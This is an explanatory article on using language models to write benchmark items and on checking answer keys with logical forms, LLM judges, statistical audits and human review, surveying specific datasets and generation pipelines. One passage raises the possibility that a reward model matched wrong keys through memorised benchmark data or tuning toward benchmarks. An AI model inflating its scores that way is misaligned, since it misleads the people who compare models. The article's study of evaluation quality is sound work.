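# Using language models to write evaluation questions, and checking the answers with logic, language models and people

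## Question-answer pairs, logical forms and the ways an answer key goes wrong

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with stored answers. A program puts each question to a model, compares the reply with the stored answer and reports the share of replies that match. Developers use these scores to choose between models, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. For a long time, students, crowdworkers, examiners and specialists wrote both the questions and the answers. Language models now write many of them, since a model can write thousands of questions at little cost. But a score means little if the stored answers are wrong, and people usually can't check every item in a set that was too large for them to write.

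An *item* is a question together with its stored answer. The *answer key* is the answer or set of answers that earns the point. In an *audit*, people carefully re-examine a sample of items to estimate how many are wrong. Audits are slow, so benchmark builders also want checks that a computer can run, some of which require the question in a form that a computer can execute.

### One question written three ways

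Which nominee for the Nobel Peace Prize founded the International Volapük Academy? Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, use a version of this question to show a language model what a good item looks like. The key is Johann Martin Schleyer, who invented Volapük, an artificial language. The facts behind it come from Wikidata, a public *knowledge graph*, which is a store of facts as subject-relation-object triples. Two triples matter here:

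- Johann Martin Schleyer – nominated for – Nobel Peace Prize
- International Volapük Academy – founded by – Johann Martin Schleyer

In SPARQL, the usual query language for knowledge graphs, the question becomes:

```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  ?x wdt:P1411 wd:Q35637 .
  wd:Q3358168 wdt:P112 ?x .
}
```

Wikidata gives every relation a number that starts with P and every entity a number that starts with Q. P1411 is "nominated for", Q35637 the Nobel Peace Prize, Q3358168 the academy and P112 "founded by". The computer looks for every value of ?x that turns both lines into triples in the graph. In the two triples above, the only such value is Q12712, which is Schleyer. SQL does the same kind of work for data in tables.

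In first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations, the condition on the answer x reads:

NominatedFor(x, PeacePrize) ∧ FoundedBy(Academy, x)

The sign ∧ means "and". Given the two triples as premises, a theorem prover can derive the formula with Schleyer in place of x. It would need more premises to prove that Schleyer is the *only* answer, because these two don't rule out a second founder of the academy. A query engine avoids this problem by treating any fact missing from the graph as false, which is convenient but can leave the answer key incomplete.

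The query and the formula are both *logical forms*, meaning they state a question formally so that a computer can run or prove them. *Symbolic verification* means running or proving the logical form and comparing the result with the key. *Semantic verification* means checking, usually with a language model, that the question, the logical form and the key agree in meaning.

The two checks can disagree. Without its first line, the SPARQL query still returns Schleyer, provided the graph lists no other founder. The item passes the symbolic check because the result matches the key, although the query no longer has anything to do with the Nobel Prize. Catching this error requires comparing the meaning of the query with that of the question. In the opposite case, the query translates the question perfectly but a triple in the graph is false, and comparing meanings does not reveal the error. *Hybrid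 verification* accepts an item only if it passes both checks.

To compare meanings, builders often use an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to grade or accept an item or an answer. Another technique is *back-translation*, in which a model turns the logical form back into plain language, or the reverse, and compares the result with the original. Two rates describe how any such filter performs. If a pipeline generates 1,000 items and 600 pass every check, its *acceptance rate* is 60%. If 30 of those 600 are wrong, its *accepted-error rate* is 5%. A filter with a low acceptance rate can still have a high accepted-error rate.

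### The kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues, who also built a question generator, audited 16 published datasets of questions over knowledge graphs. Their examples cover most of the ways an answer key can go wrong.

Some keys do not fit their question. In WebQSP, one of the two most used of these datasets, the question "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" has the key 2005, which is a year, not a place. This is an *annotation error*, a mismatch between the parts of an item, and a simple test of the answer's type would catch it. In QALD-9-Plus, a multilingual dataset, the key to a question about whom Bill Clinton's daughter married is Chelsea Clinton, the daughter herself. A type test would miss this error because the key is a person, as the question requires.

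A *factual error* is a key that is false, outdated or incomplete about the world. For example, WebQSP gives 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, but he made his debut that year and returned in 1995. A key can also become outdated without anyone having made a mistake. The WebQSP key for "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who held the office from 2011 to 2016. WebQSP is based on Freebase, a knowledge graph whose maintenance ended in 2016, and every model that names the current president is marked wrong.

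Incomplete keys also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Dynamic-KGQA, a dataset that language models generated in 2025, has a question about an American actress known for her work in a film in which she also acted. The only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan, but Barbra Streisand, Angelina Jolie and many others also fit. Adding names to the key would hardly help, because the question is too loose to have a definite set of answers. Other questions need only a corrected key. The dataset GraphQuestions has a question asking for the heraldic supporters of the British coat of arms, and its key includes the lion but omits the unicorn.

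No answer key can be right if the question is ambiguous or unanswerable. In "What does George Wilson do for a living?", the name could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, the neighbour in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace* or one of several athletes. "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" has no factual answer, whatever the date. One question in the KQA Pro dataset is whether Bristol or Jerusalem lies lower, but the catalogue number given for Jerusalem belongs to a musician of that name.

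Finally, a correct reply can be marked wrong even when the key is sound. Most of these datasets use exact matching, which accepts a reply only if it equals the key character for character. The WebQSP key for the name of the Australian dollar is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions. GPT-4o scored 90.4% under exact matching and 95.7% after an LLM judge reconsidered the replies that had failed the match.

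### How common the errors are

Zhang and colleagues drew 300 items from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the other datasets, more than 1,000 in all. They took larger samples from CWQ and WebQSP because around 30 recent papers on question answering with knowledge graphs had used one or both. Two annotators with experience in the field reviewed each item independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the answer was correct, whether the question was clear and, where a dataset supplied a SPARQL query, whether the query matched the question.

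| Dataset | Knowledge graph | Year | Items in sample | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBaseQA | Freebase | 2019 | 60 | 98.67 |
| CFQ | Freebase | 2020 | 60 | 71.67 |
| GraphQuestions | Freebase | 2016 | 60 | 70.00 |
| KQA Pro | Freebase, Wikidata | 2022 | 60 | 66.67 |
| CSQA | Wikidata | 2018 | 60 | 65.00 |
| ComplexQuestions | Freebase | 2016 | 60 | 63.33 |
| QALD-9-Plus | DBpedia, Wikidata | 2022 | 60 | 63.33 |
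| QALD-9 | DBpedia | 2018 | 60 | 61.67 |
| WebQSP | Freebase | 2016 | 100 | 52.00 |
| CWQ | Freebase | 2018 | 300 | 49.33 |
| Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 2025 | 60 | 45.00 |
| SimpleDBpediaQA | DBpedia | 2018 | 60 | 43.33 |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | DBpedia, Wikidata | 2017, 2019 | 60 | 38.34 |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 2020 | 60 | 30.00 |
| MetaQA | WikiMovies | 2018 | 60 | 20.00 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 57%, though the unweighted mean of the rows is closer to 56%. CWQ's figure is low partly because its makers built it by extending WebQSP questions into more complicated ones.

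The figures for single datasets are rough. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way with 60 items, and a little under six with CWQ's 300. The 98.67% given for FreeBaseQA cannot be right, because no whole number of items out of 60 gives that percentage. The annotators were also sometimes strict, objecting to "What is measured in Scoville units?", with the key "pungency", because "spiciness" would also work. A more lenient reader would get a higher average, but hardly one high enough to make WebQSP or CWQ a trustworthy test.

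Question sets written by people and by language models both contain many errors. Language models wrote Dynamic-KGQA, and 45% of its sampled items were correct. Experts wrote the questions for GrailQA and crowdworkers paraphrased them, and 30% of its sampled items were correct. Auditors have also found faults in collections of SQL queries and first-order formulas.

### Keys that people wrote

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best-known benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain errors. Some are copying errors, where the source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C. Others are harder to spot, such as a question that is missing the context it depends on. The study's corrected sample, MMLU-Redux, has since been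 used to measure how well other checks work.

On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a new check of MMLU's answer key, which EconoTimes summarised in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. The expert review behind MMLU-Redux had already found the key wrong in 34 of these. Yue and Vance found it wrong in 29 of the remaining 35 and left six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 settled cases. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the second, experts chose an option that neither the models nor the key had given.

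One of the 63 questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook result because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

When all the models disagree with a key, the key is usually wrong, but this test misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already found and corrected 85 wrong keys among the questions in the comparison. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those wrong keys, so the test would have missed the other 51, or 60%. A wrong key goes undetected if even one model agrees with it, whether from memory or by mistake. Including the 29 newly found errors, the comparison contains at least 114 wrong keys, about 2% of its questions.

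Twelve models agreeing is also weaker evidence than twelve independent experts agreeing would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. So a unanimous vote against a key is a good reason for a person to check it. The 63 cases count as errors because MMLU-Redux's human reviewers checked 34 of them and Yue and Vance checked the other 29.

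Even questions written by experts can contain many errors. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, estimated from second reviews of a random subsample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. The early estimate may have been so low because a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and a reviewer who reads a solution without redoing it can easily miss a mistake.

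### Finding suspect keys from the pattern of answers

Unanimity uses only the extreme case. A group at Stanford University has worked out how to use the whole pattern of right and wrong answers, with methods that designers of school examinations have used for decades. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from a table with one row per model, one column per question, and a 1 wherever the model matched the key. They then take the common practice of summing up a model by its average score at its word. If the total score really captures everything the table can reveal about a model's ability, and if answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, then the probability that model *i* gets question *j* right must have the form

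P = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ the question's difficulty, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Psychologists know this as the Rasch model. Under it, every question becomes easier as ability rises. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get any other question right, and success on a single question should go with a high total.

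When a question's key is wrong, strong models lose the point by giving the true answer, while weaker models sometimes gain it by matching the key. Truong and colleagues compute three statistics for each question: its average correlation with the other questions, a related coefficient that scales the association by what chance would produce, and its correlation with the total score. They send the questions with the lowest values to an expert.

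They tested the statistics on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics found these faster than simple measures of disagreement did, but none found them all, and each missed different ones. In the best result from nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions. Most of the benchmarks produced more false alarms. The Stanford AI Lab describes the problems found in ThaiExam, a set of Thai examination questions, including errors made by software that read the printed questions and confused the Thai numerals for seven and three, which look alike.

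The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. If models that are strong in one of the tested skills tend to be weak in another, a good question can correlate negatively with the rest, as Truong and colleagues show in their derivation. The method also cannot compute a correlation for a question that every model misses, but Yue and Vance's unanimity test works in that case.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible model that gives each question its own ceiling, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key. They fit each question twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the question if the fit at 0 is better. They used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models, judged the key wrong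 for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. This figure therefore measures agreement with language models, not human experts.

Many of these errors came from older benchmarks, which builders often reuse to make new ones. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K and other sources copied unchanged into later datasets, sometimes across many variants of the same question.

### What wrong keys do to a score

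Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's keys are wrong. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, the share of questions it gets right where the key is sound, and let *m* be the probability that its answer matches the key where the key is wrong. The sound items add (1 − *e*)*a* to the score and the others add *em*, so

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

Measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by *e*(*m* − *a*). A model loses points whenever it matches wrong keys less often than right ones, and for a given *m*, a more accurate model loses more.

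When *e* = 0.10, a model with *a* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.2 scores 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875. A weaker model with *a* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.7 scores 0.81 + 0.07 = 0.88 and ranks above it. A weaker model outranks a better one whenever the gap in true accuracy is smaller than *e*/(1 − *e*) times the weaker model's lead in *m*. Here that threshold is 5.6 points, and the gap in true accuracy is 5. With half as many wrong keys, the threshold falls to 2.6 points and the better model ranks higher.

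A gap in *m* as large as that is unlikely without a special cause, because a correct answer cannot match a false key. A model that is right on 90% of the questions with false keys, as it is elsewhere, can match at most 10% of those keys. If both models in the example were as accurate on the miskeyed questions as on the rest, wrong keys on a tenth of the questions could reverse a true gap of at most about one point. A model with an *m* of 0.7 may have memorised the key from a public copy of the benchmark, or learned from the same faulty source. When a key is incomplete or ambiguous rather than false, the keyed answer may be acceptable too, so a high *m* does not indicate a problem.

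Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed suspiciously often with wrong answer keys. It is a reward model, which scores other models' replies by how much people would like them. It agreed with 78% of the wrong keys that their method had detected, against 38% for similar models. On a benchmark with 5% wrong keys, that difference would add two percentage points to its score. Its training data, 40 million pairs of replies from public collections, may overlap with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

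Rankings are most fragile when the leading models have nearly equal scores, because a small *e* is then enough to change their order. On GSM8K, where the best models score close to 100%, Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark's revision and second from the top after it.

Elsewhere, removing questions with disputed keys hardly changes the models' ranking. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve models on medical questions. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 of the answer keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, went over every objection. Objections to 125 keys survived. The rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, because most of the 612 questions were ones on which the leading models had disagreed or none of the twelve had matched the key. Only 22 of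 the 125 keys were simply wrong, while the largest group, 63, belonged to ambiguous or flawed questions. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking changed only for DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had tied at 86.83% and now differed by 0.3 points.

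## How language models write questions and answers

Errors enter an item at different points, depending largely on which part is produced first. In *text-first* generation, a language model reads a document or an instruction and writes a question with its answer. In *structure-first* generation, a program works out the answer and the model only puts the problem into words. In *joint* generation, the model writes the question, the answer key and the logical form together.

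| Order | What goes in | What comes out | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | A document, or only a description of what to test | A question and a key, sometimes with supporting quotations | The source, the model's reading of it, the question and the key |
| Structure first | Rules, facts or ranges of values | A computed key, or a test that any correct answer must pass, and then a question | Mainly the wording |
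| Joint | Facts from a knowledge graph or database | A question, a key and a query | Mismatches between the parts, or one misreading repeated in several of them |

Structure-first generation is older than today's language models. In *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, Wang, Berant and Liang (2015) used a simple grammar to generate logical forms, each with a clumsy sentence meant to capture its meaning. Crowdworkers then paraphrased the sentences into natural English, which is much easier than writing queries. GrailQA, which did badly in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, also relied on crowdworkers' paraphrases. By 2022, language models were writing whole items. That year, Perez and colleagues released a collection that tests models for 154 behaviours, including political views and traits that could make advanced AI dangerous. Crowdworkers judged more than 95% of the labels they checked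 to be correct. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* later examined the collection and found hallucinations, answer options that contained hints, and missing questions. The human-written items used for comparison also had quality problems.

### From a document to a question

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool of the same name that turns any collection of documents into a benchmark. The tool first converts PDFs, Word files and web pages into Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and tables. A vision model writes a description of each image, so a question about a chart depends on that model having described the chart correctly.

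The tool then cuts the text into chunks. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tool adds sentences to a chunk one at a time. Once the chunk has reached a minimum length, the tool starts a new one if the next sentence is too unlike the previous one, or if adding it would exceed the maximum length. For multi-hop questions, which need more than one passage, the tool also joins several chunks picked at random from the document. These chunks may be unrelated, so a model told to ask about all of them may invent a connection.

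A chunk can be hard to understand on its own, so another model first summarises the whole document, usually in three to five sentences. The generating model receives each chunk with this summary and instructions about the types and difficulty of the questions. It decides how many questions to write, but must give each one an answer and exact quotations from the chunk that support the answer. Several models do this for the same chunk and the tool pools their questions, because models differ in what they tend to ask about. Shashidhar and colleagues tried 26 models from seven families.

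The quotations make an automatic check possible. For a quotation *q* and a chunk *c*, the program looks for the passage *s* in *c* that matches best:

ratio(*q*, *c*) = max over *s* of 2·M(*q*, *s*) / (|*q*| + |*s*|)

Here |*q*| and |*s*| are lengths in characters, and M(*q*, *s*) is the number of characters that the two share in the same order. An exact quotation scores 1, and a 100-character quotation with five characters altered scores about 0.95. The program averages the ratios of an item's quotations and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85. An item with two exact quotations and a third that scores only 0.6 therefore passes, with an average of 0.87.

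A bigger weakness is that the check only establishes that the quoted words are in the document, and they may have nothing to do with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a news report about a woman who had died to write a question about how many children she had. It gave the correct answer, four, but the supporting quotation was a sentence about how positive she always was. The quotation matches the report almost perfectly, yet the human reviewers marked the item invalid.

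The key was at least right in that case, but not for a question that a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, wrote about how a baby's death in daycare had influenced testimony on a bill in Idaho. According to the article, the baby's uncle told the story to a committee, which then passed the bill by five votes to four. The key wrongly describes this as a pivotal moment that moved the committee members and strengthened the opposition. The quotation, about the mother learning of the death, is genuine, so a quotation check wouldn't catch this error. Such a check also can't detect that a document is wrong or out of date, which would make the key wrong or out of date too.

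When several models write questions about the same chunk, many of the questions are near-duplicates. The program groups questions whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and keeps one question from each group. The final score weights that question by the size of its group, so that subjects the models chose often still count for more. As a result, a wrong answer key for a question that represents a group of ten affects the score ten times as much as a wrong key for a question that had no duplicates.

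Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 annotators review 2,000 of the questions, with three annotators per question. By majority vote, about 85% were valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the document and the quotations. The list of criteria does not include the correctness of the key, so 85% is not the share of correct keys. For example, the item about the four children counts as invalid although its key is right. The rate depended on the model that wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96%, but its questions were much alike, with a diversity score of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity score, 0.93, and 81% of its questions were valid. DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures, with a diversity score of 0.90 and 90% of its questions valid.

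In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) describe a program that usually splits a document at its section breaks. Before writing any questions, a model lists the topics in each section that would make good, difficult questions for an expert. It then writes one question per topic, with an answer and an explanation of why the answer is right. The explanation is used only to make wrong answers less likely and is not included in the benchmark.

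Listing the topics first stops the model from repeatedly asking about the most obvious fact in a passage. Majurski and Matuszek also tried removing similar topics with an embedding model, as YourBench does with questions, but saw no satisfying improvement. Three documents of roughly 30 sections each gave them between 194 and 235 questions.

A review of 120 questions that the model gpt-oss-120b wrote from six textbooks found that 111 were well formed and had correct answers. That is an error rate of 7.5%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The textbooks fully supported 104 of the 120 items. Most of the other 16 either contained correct information that was missing from the textbook or referred to the text in a way that made the question unanswerable without it. To prevent such references, YourBench's instructions forbid phrases such as "according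 to the document".

The reviewers rejected a question about which protective films form on the copper of the Statue of Liberty and on stainless steel, "based on the descriptions provided". For stainless steel, the answer key gives "chromium oxide", while the textbook mentions only that the chromium forms an oxide layer. The reviewers marked the key as incorrect. The film on stainless steel does consist of chromium oxide, so the key is right about the steel but goes beyond the text. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test knowledge of chemistry or of the book.

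A more capable generator doesn't necessarily stay closer to the text. OpenAI's o4-mini expanded on the passages with its own knowledge, and an LLM judge rated its questions as less well supported than those of medium-sized models, which mostly restated the passages. Microsoft's phi-4 often added irrelevant material from outside the passages.

Questions that make sense without the document also tend to be long, and Majurski and Matuszek found that the longest ones were easier for the models taking the test. One question asks for the year in which French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg and so protected the approach to Quebec. Its original wording repeats the source sentence almost exactly, leaving out the year. With GPT-4.1 mini as the generator, the questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%, which makes such a set useless for comparing models even if all its answer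 keys are right.

### From an instruction alone

Sometimes no suitable document exists, or privacy rules forbid using one. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini only a description of the skill to test and the format of the items. It wrote questions on mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning, which they compared with three established benchmarks (MATH, MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag). They then built a generator, BenchMaker, to correct the faults they found.

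| Skill | Source of the items | Key correctness | Word variety | Difficulty control | Error rate on hardest items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 1.000 | 8.032 | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| | Plain prompt | 0.692 | 7.105 | 0.115 | 0.570 |
| | BenchMaker | 0.922 | 8.930 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| Language understanding | MMLU-Pro | 1.000 | 10.404 | – | 0.654 |
| | Plain prompt | 0.882 | 9.608 | 0.037 | 0.532 |
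| | BenchMaker | 1.032 | 10.166 | 0.461 | 0.642 |
| Commonsense reasoning | HellaSwag | 1.000 | 9.167 | – | 0.481 |
| | Plain prompt | 0.878 | 8.165 | 0.062 | 0.536 |
| | BenchMaker | 0.987 | 9.052 | 0.445 | 0.634 |

Key correctness is the average score from an LLM judge, o3-mini, scaled so that the established benchmark gets 1, not the percentage of correct keys. The judge gave BenchMaker's keys 1.032, slightly above those of MMLU-Pro, which took many of its questions from MMLU and may contain some of MMLU's errors. Word variety is the entropy of the word frequencies, which is higher when a text uses more distinct words and uses them more evenly. Difficulty control is the rank correlation between an item's difficulty label and the share of 21 models that got the item wrong. The last column is the share of wrong answers on the items labelled hardest.

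The plain prompt produced relevant questions, but many of the answer keys were wrong, especially in mathematics. The questions also used a narrower range of words. The difficulty labels were nearly worthless, since other models were barely more likely to get a question wrong if it was labelled hard than if it was labelled easy.

To get more answer keys right, BenchMaker has the model check its work after each part of the item (the question, the reasoning and the answer) and start again if it finds an error. In mathematics, this raised key correctness from 0.660 to 0.928, whereas a single check at the end had brought only minor gains in mathematics and little elsewhere. The model then answers its own question several times without the key. If the most common answer differs from the key, the model compares the reasoning behind each and picks the better one, which raised key correctness to 0.987.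 These steps catch occasional mistakes, but if the model consistently gets a fact wrong, its repeated answers will match the wrong key and the error will go unnoticed.

The repeated answers also provide a better measure of difficulty. For each question, BenchMaker computes

γ = share of the model's *T* attempts that disagree with the key

and uses γ as the difficulty label. This more than doubled the rank correlation in mathematics, from 0.202 to 0.424. To get harder questions, the program shows the model the items with the highest γ so far and asks for one that is harder still. It also supplies strategies that the model wrote earlier, such as requiring more steps of reasoning. Adding more answer options, another way to make questions harder, soon stopped helping, perhaps because the model ran out of convincing wrong answers.

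However, γ can be high either because the question is hard or because its key is wrong. If the model solves a miskeyed question correctly every time, γ is 1, the highest possible value. Comparing the two lines of reasoning should catch many miskeyed questions, but any that remain look like excellent hard questions, and the program may use them as examples for the next ones. In mathematics, key correctness fell from 0.987 to 0.922 as Yuan and colleagues added the two methods for making questions harder. Harder questions are also harder to answer correctly, which alone could explain the fall.

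The same confusion affects the error rates in the table. When Yuan and colleagues improved the answer keys in mathematics, before adding methods for making questions harder, the error rate on the hardest items dropped from 0.548 to 0.434. Some of the apparent difficulty probably came from correct answers that were marked wrong because the keys were wrong.

To vary its questions, BenchMaker gives each one attributes chosen at random from a list the model wrote beforehand. It also generates five candidates at a time and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from that of the example questions. In mathematics, these steps raised word variety from 7.105 to 8.627, but the correctness of the answer keys fell from 0.692 to 0.660, possibly because the attributes restricted what the model could write. The more varied questions did not produce more varied patterns of right and wrong answers from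 the tested models. Having the model write as different personas did little to improve the mathematics questions.

Yuan and colleagues reviewed 80 of the finished items themselves. Three had wrong answer keys and three more had confusing questions, which is an error rate of 7.5% among the accepted items. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be twice as high. The items cost about half a US cent each, and at that price this error rate may be acceptable for a rough comparison of models, but not for a test on which the best models differ by a point or two.

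They also argue that wrong keys do not change which model comes out ahead in such comparisons. Their derivation assumes that the wrong keys are random and that all models match them equally often, so the better model still scores higher, although its lead shrinks and takes more questions to detect. But the errors in a generated key are the generating model's own mistakes rather than random ones, so a model that makes the same mistakes will match more of the wrong keys than other models do.

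Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) at Deutsche Bank also generate questions without using documents in *STELLAR-E*, since banks and hospitals often cannot use real data. A person lists the types of question wanted. A model proposes topics, writes questions on a random selection of them, and then writes the answers in a separate step. An LLM judge scores the questions and answers from 1 to 10, and anything below 8 goes back to the generating model with comments. The pipeline discards an item only if several attempts fail to improve it. Sordo and colleagues criticise YourBench and BenchAgents for dropping items that fail a check instead of revising them, because this shrinks the benchmark.

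Repairing an item until a judge model accepts it leaves in any error the judge fails to detect. Sordo and colleagues used Gemini models as both generator and judge, but note that a judge from a different model family could be less biased. Their pipeline also rewrites the questions to make them hard enough that language models fail, then relies on a language model to answer them correctly.

### Computing the answer first

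*Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ProverGen, a system that generates logic puzzles. Each puzzle states some facts and rules and asks whether a further statement is true, false or uncertain. The language model Llama 3.1 70B supplies the words, and the answers come from the theorem prover Prover9.

The program first picks a name from lists of popular baby and pet names, and a keyword from a dictionary database. Given the name Sawyer and the keyword "elegant", for example, the model writes a short background story. The puzzle is added later, and the story gives it a setting so that the finished puzzles don't all sound alike.

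The program then builds the puzzle backwards from its conclusion. Suppose the conclusion, f₃, is to be true. The program picks a rule at random:

(f₁ ∧ f₂) → f₃

This means "if f₁ and f₂, then f₃". Prover9 works out which values make the conclusion follow, in this case f₁ and f₂ both true. Each of them now needs support of its own. For f₁, the program might pick

f₅ → (f₁ ⊕ f₄)

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two statements is true. If f₅ is true and f₄ is false, f₁ must be true. The program continues in this way until the chain of reasoning has the intended length, up to nine steps in the hardest puzzles. Working forwards from arbitrary facts could produce nonsense, such as a Sawyer who is at once a poet, a visitor from Mars and a large, fluffy cat.

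The next step adds distractions. Some are facts or rules about a different character. Others concern the right character but don't help solve the puzzle. For example, when d₁ is true and d₂ is unknown, the rule (d₁ ⊕ d₂) → f₁ doesn't determine f₁, because its condition may or may not hold. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 50.0% of the hardest puzzles. It solved 57.4% after Qi and colleagues removed the distractions, and 62.4% when they also put the premises in logical order.

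The model turns the formulas into sentences only at the end. It replaces symbols such as f₄ with descriptions that fit the story, such as "is a musician", and writes two versions of each rule, a universal one and one that applies only to Sawyer. It picks the universal version if that agrees with common sense, and otherwise the one about Sawyer. For example, "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" fails this test because most people are neither.

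The answer key is guaranteed to be correct for the formulas, because it is proved from them rather than worked out by a model. But the models taking the test are given sentences, which may not match the formulas. Suppose that, according to the formulas, Sawyer is a poet or a musician but not both, and he is a poet. Then he is not a musician, so the key for "Sawyer is a musician" is "false". If the model that puts the rule into words leaves out "but not both", the correct answer becomes "uncertain", but the key is still "false".

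Words can also carry information that the formulas lack. If one symbol becomes "is a poet" and another "is a writer", Prover9 treats the two as unrelated and may return "uncertain" for a statement that any reader would infer. Only a semantic check can reveal either error, because the formulas are correct.

*BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) uses the structure-first order for tasks that have many correct answers. It divides the work among four agents, each of which is GPT-4o with its own instructions. For a benchmark on scheduling meetings, the planning agent lists what can vary, such as the number of participants and the days available, and the constraints a solution must meet, such as the length of the meeting and the breaks around it. The generation agent first writes code that picks values at random, then puts the problem into words. The verification agent checks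 each problem, and the evaluation agent writes the code or instructions for grading the replies. Human developers can revise the plan and review the code.

Many different times may suit everyone, so the grading code tests whether a proposed time meets each condition instead of comparing it with a single key. Code can also check before the test whether any suitable time exists, and 93% of the scheduling problems passed this check. Sordo and colleagues object that the agents check problems one at a time and never check the variety of the whole set, and that manual code review makes large benchmarks impractical, though Butt and colleagues produced 2,000 problems for each of their two benchmarks.

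The second benchmark asks for long texts that meet a list of conditions, such as covering a topic in a certain paragraph or covering several topics in a certain order. Only 73% of the tasks passed the check for whether they were possible, because the generation agent tended to write contradictory conditions about position and order. Code can compare time slots, but a language model had to judge whether conditions expressed in words could all be met. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 76% of the time on a sample of 50 tasks. Although code had drawn the conditions at random, the benchmark lost the main advantage of computing the answer first.

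### Writing the question, key and query together

In joint generation, the model receives a set of facts, typically a small part of a knowledge graph, and writes a question, an answer key and a query. KGQAGen, from Zhang and colleagues, works this way. Because the model chooses what to ask, its questions can be more varied than ProverGen's puzzles, which must fit a fixed set of rule patterns. A computer can also run the query to check the key against the data, whereas a text-first generator produces nothing that a computer can run.

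The model may get any of the three parts wrong: the question, the key or the query. For example, Wikidata records that Schleyer was nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize and that he founded the International Volapük Academy. Given these two facts, the model might mistake the nomination for an award and ask which *winner* of the prize founded the academy, with Schleyer as the key. If it makes the same mistake in the query and uses the Wikidata relation for awards received, the query returns nothing, because Schleyer never won, and this reveals the error. If it instead copies the relation for nominations from the facts it was given, the query returns Schleyer, which matches the key, and the check misses the error in the question.

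## Checking answers by running a logical form

Running a query takes little compute, and it checks an item's answer key against the query's result without relying on anyone's judgment. KGQAGen uses only this check to decide which finished items to keep. Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen because they had found errors in 16 older datasets, and they audited a sample of the items it accepted.

### From a seed entity to a query

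KGQAGen builds each question around a *seed entity* from Wikidata. Zhang and colleagues took 16,000 seeds from Vital Articles, Wikipedia's list of its most important subjects. In their worked example, the seed is the Nobel Prize.

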